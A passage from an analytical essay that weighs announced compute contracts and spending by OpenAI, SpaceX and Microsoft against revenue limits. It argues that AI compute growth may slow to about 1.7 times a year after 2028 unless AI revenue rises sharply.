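The other side can point to contracts and construction sites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If OpenAI reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its power capacity would have grown 2.5 times a year, only a little slower than before. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* argues that SpaceX could have more than 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. It also counts another 10 gigawatts that Microsoft has contracted, with binding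 commitments worth about $300 billion.

These plans are good evidence that growth will stay fast through 2027, but weak evidence about 2029, because they depend on earnings that companies haven't yet made. SemiAnalysis discusses how a data centre could earn $100 million a year per megawatt from running models. OpenAI earned about a tenth as much per megawatt in 2025, counting all its chips.

If computation per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, as Dean assumes, spending would have to grow almost 1.8 times a year for compute purchases to keep growing at the recent 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the nearly $800 billion that the five biggest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 would become roughly $4.6 trillion by 2029. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling the revenue they had at the end of 2025, they would together earn about $2.3 trillion by then. Other companies would earn revenue too,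 but even if revenue tripled every year, investors would probably still have to cover part of the cost.

Two forecasts made for other purposes imply slower growth. Dean expected wafer limits to reduce growth in chip production to 1.25 times a year after 2027. Multiplied by his rate of improvement in the chips themselves, that gives about 1.7 times a year. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast in November 2026 but still expected spending on AI chips to more than double between 2026 and 2030. With the same 1.4-fold gain per dollar, that also gives about 1.7 times a year, or slightly more.

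After 2028, growth at about that rate seems more likely than a continuation of the recent pace, unless AI starts to earn far more than it does now. A forecaster who extends the chip trend to 2030 is therefore also assuming that AI's revenue will rise that much, even if the model doesn't include revenue.
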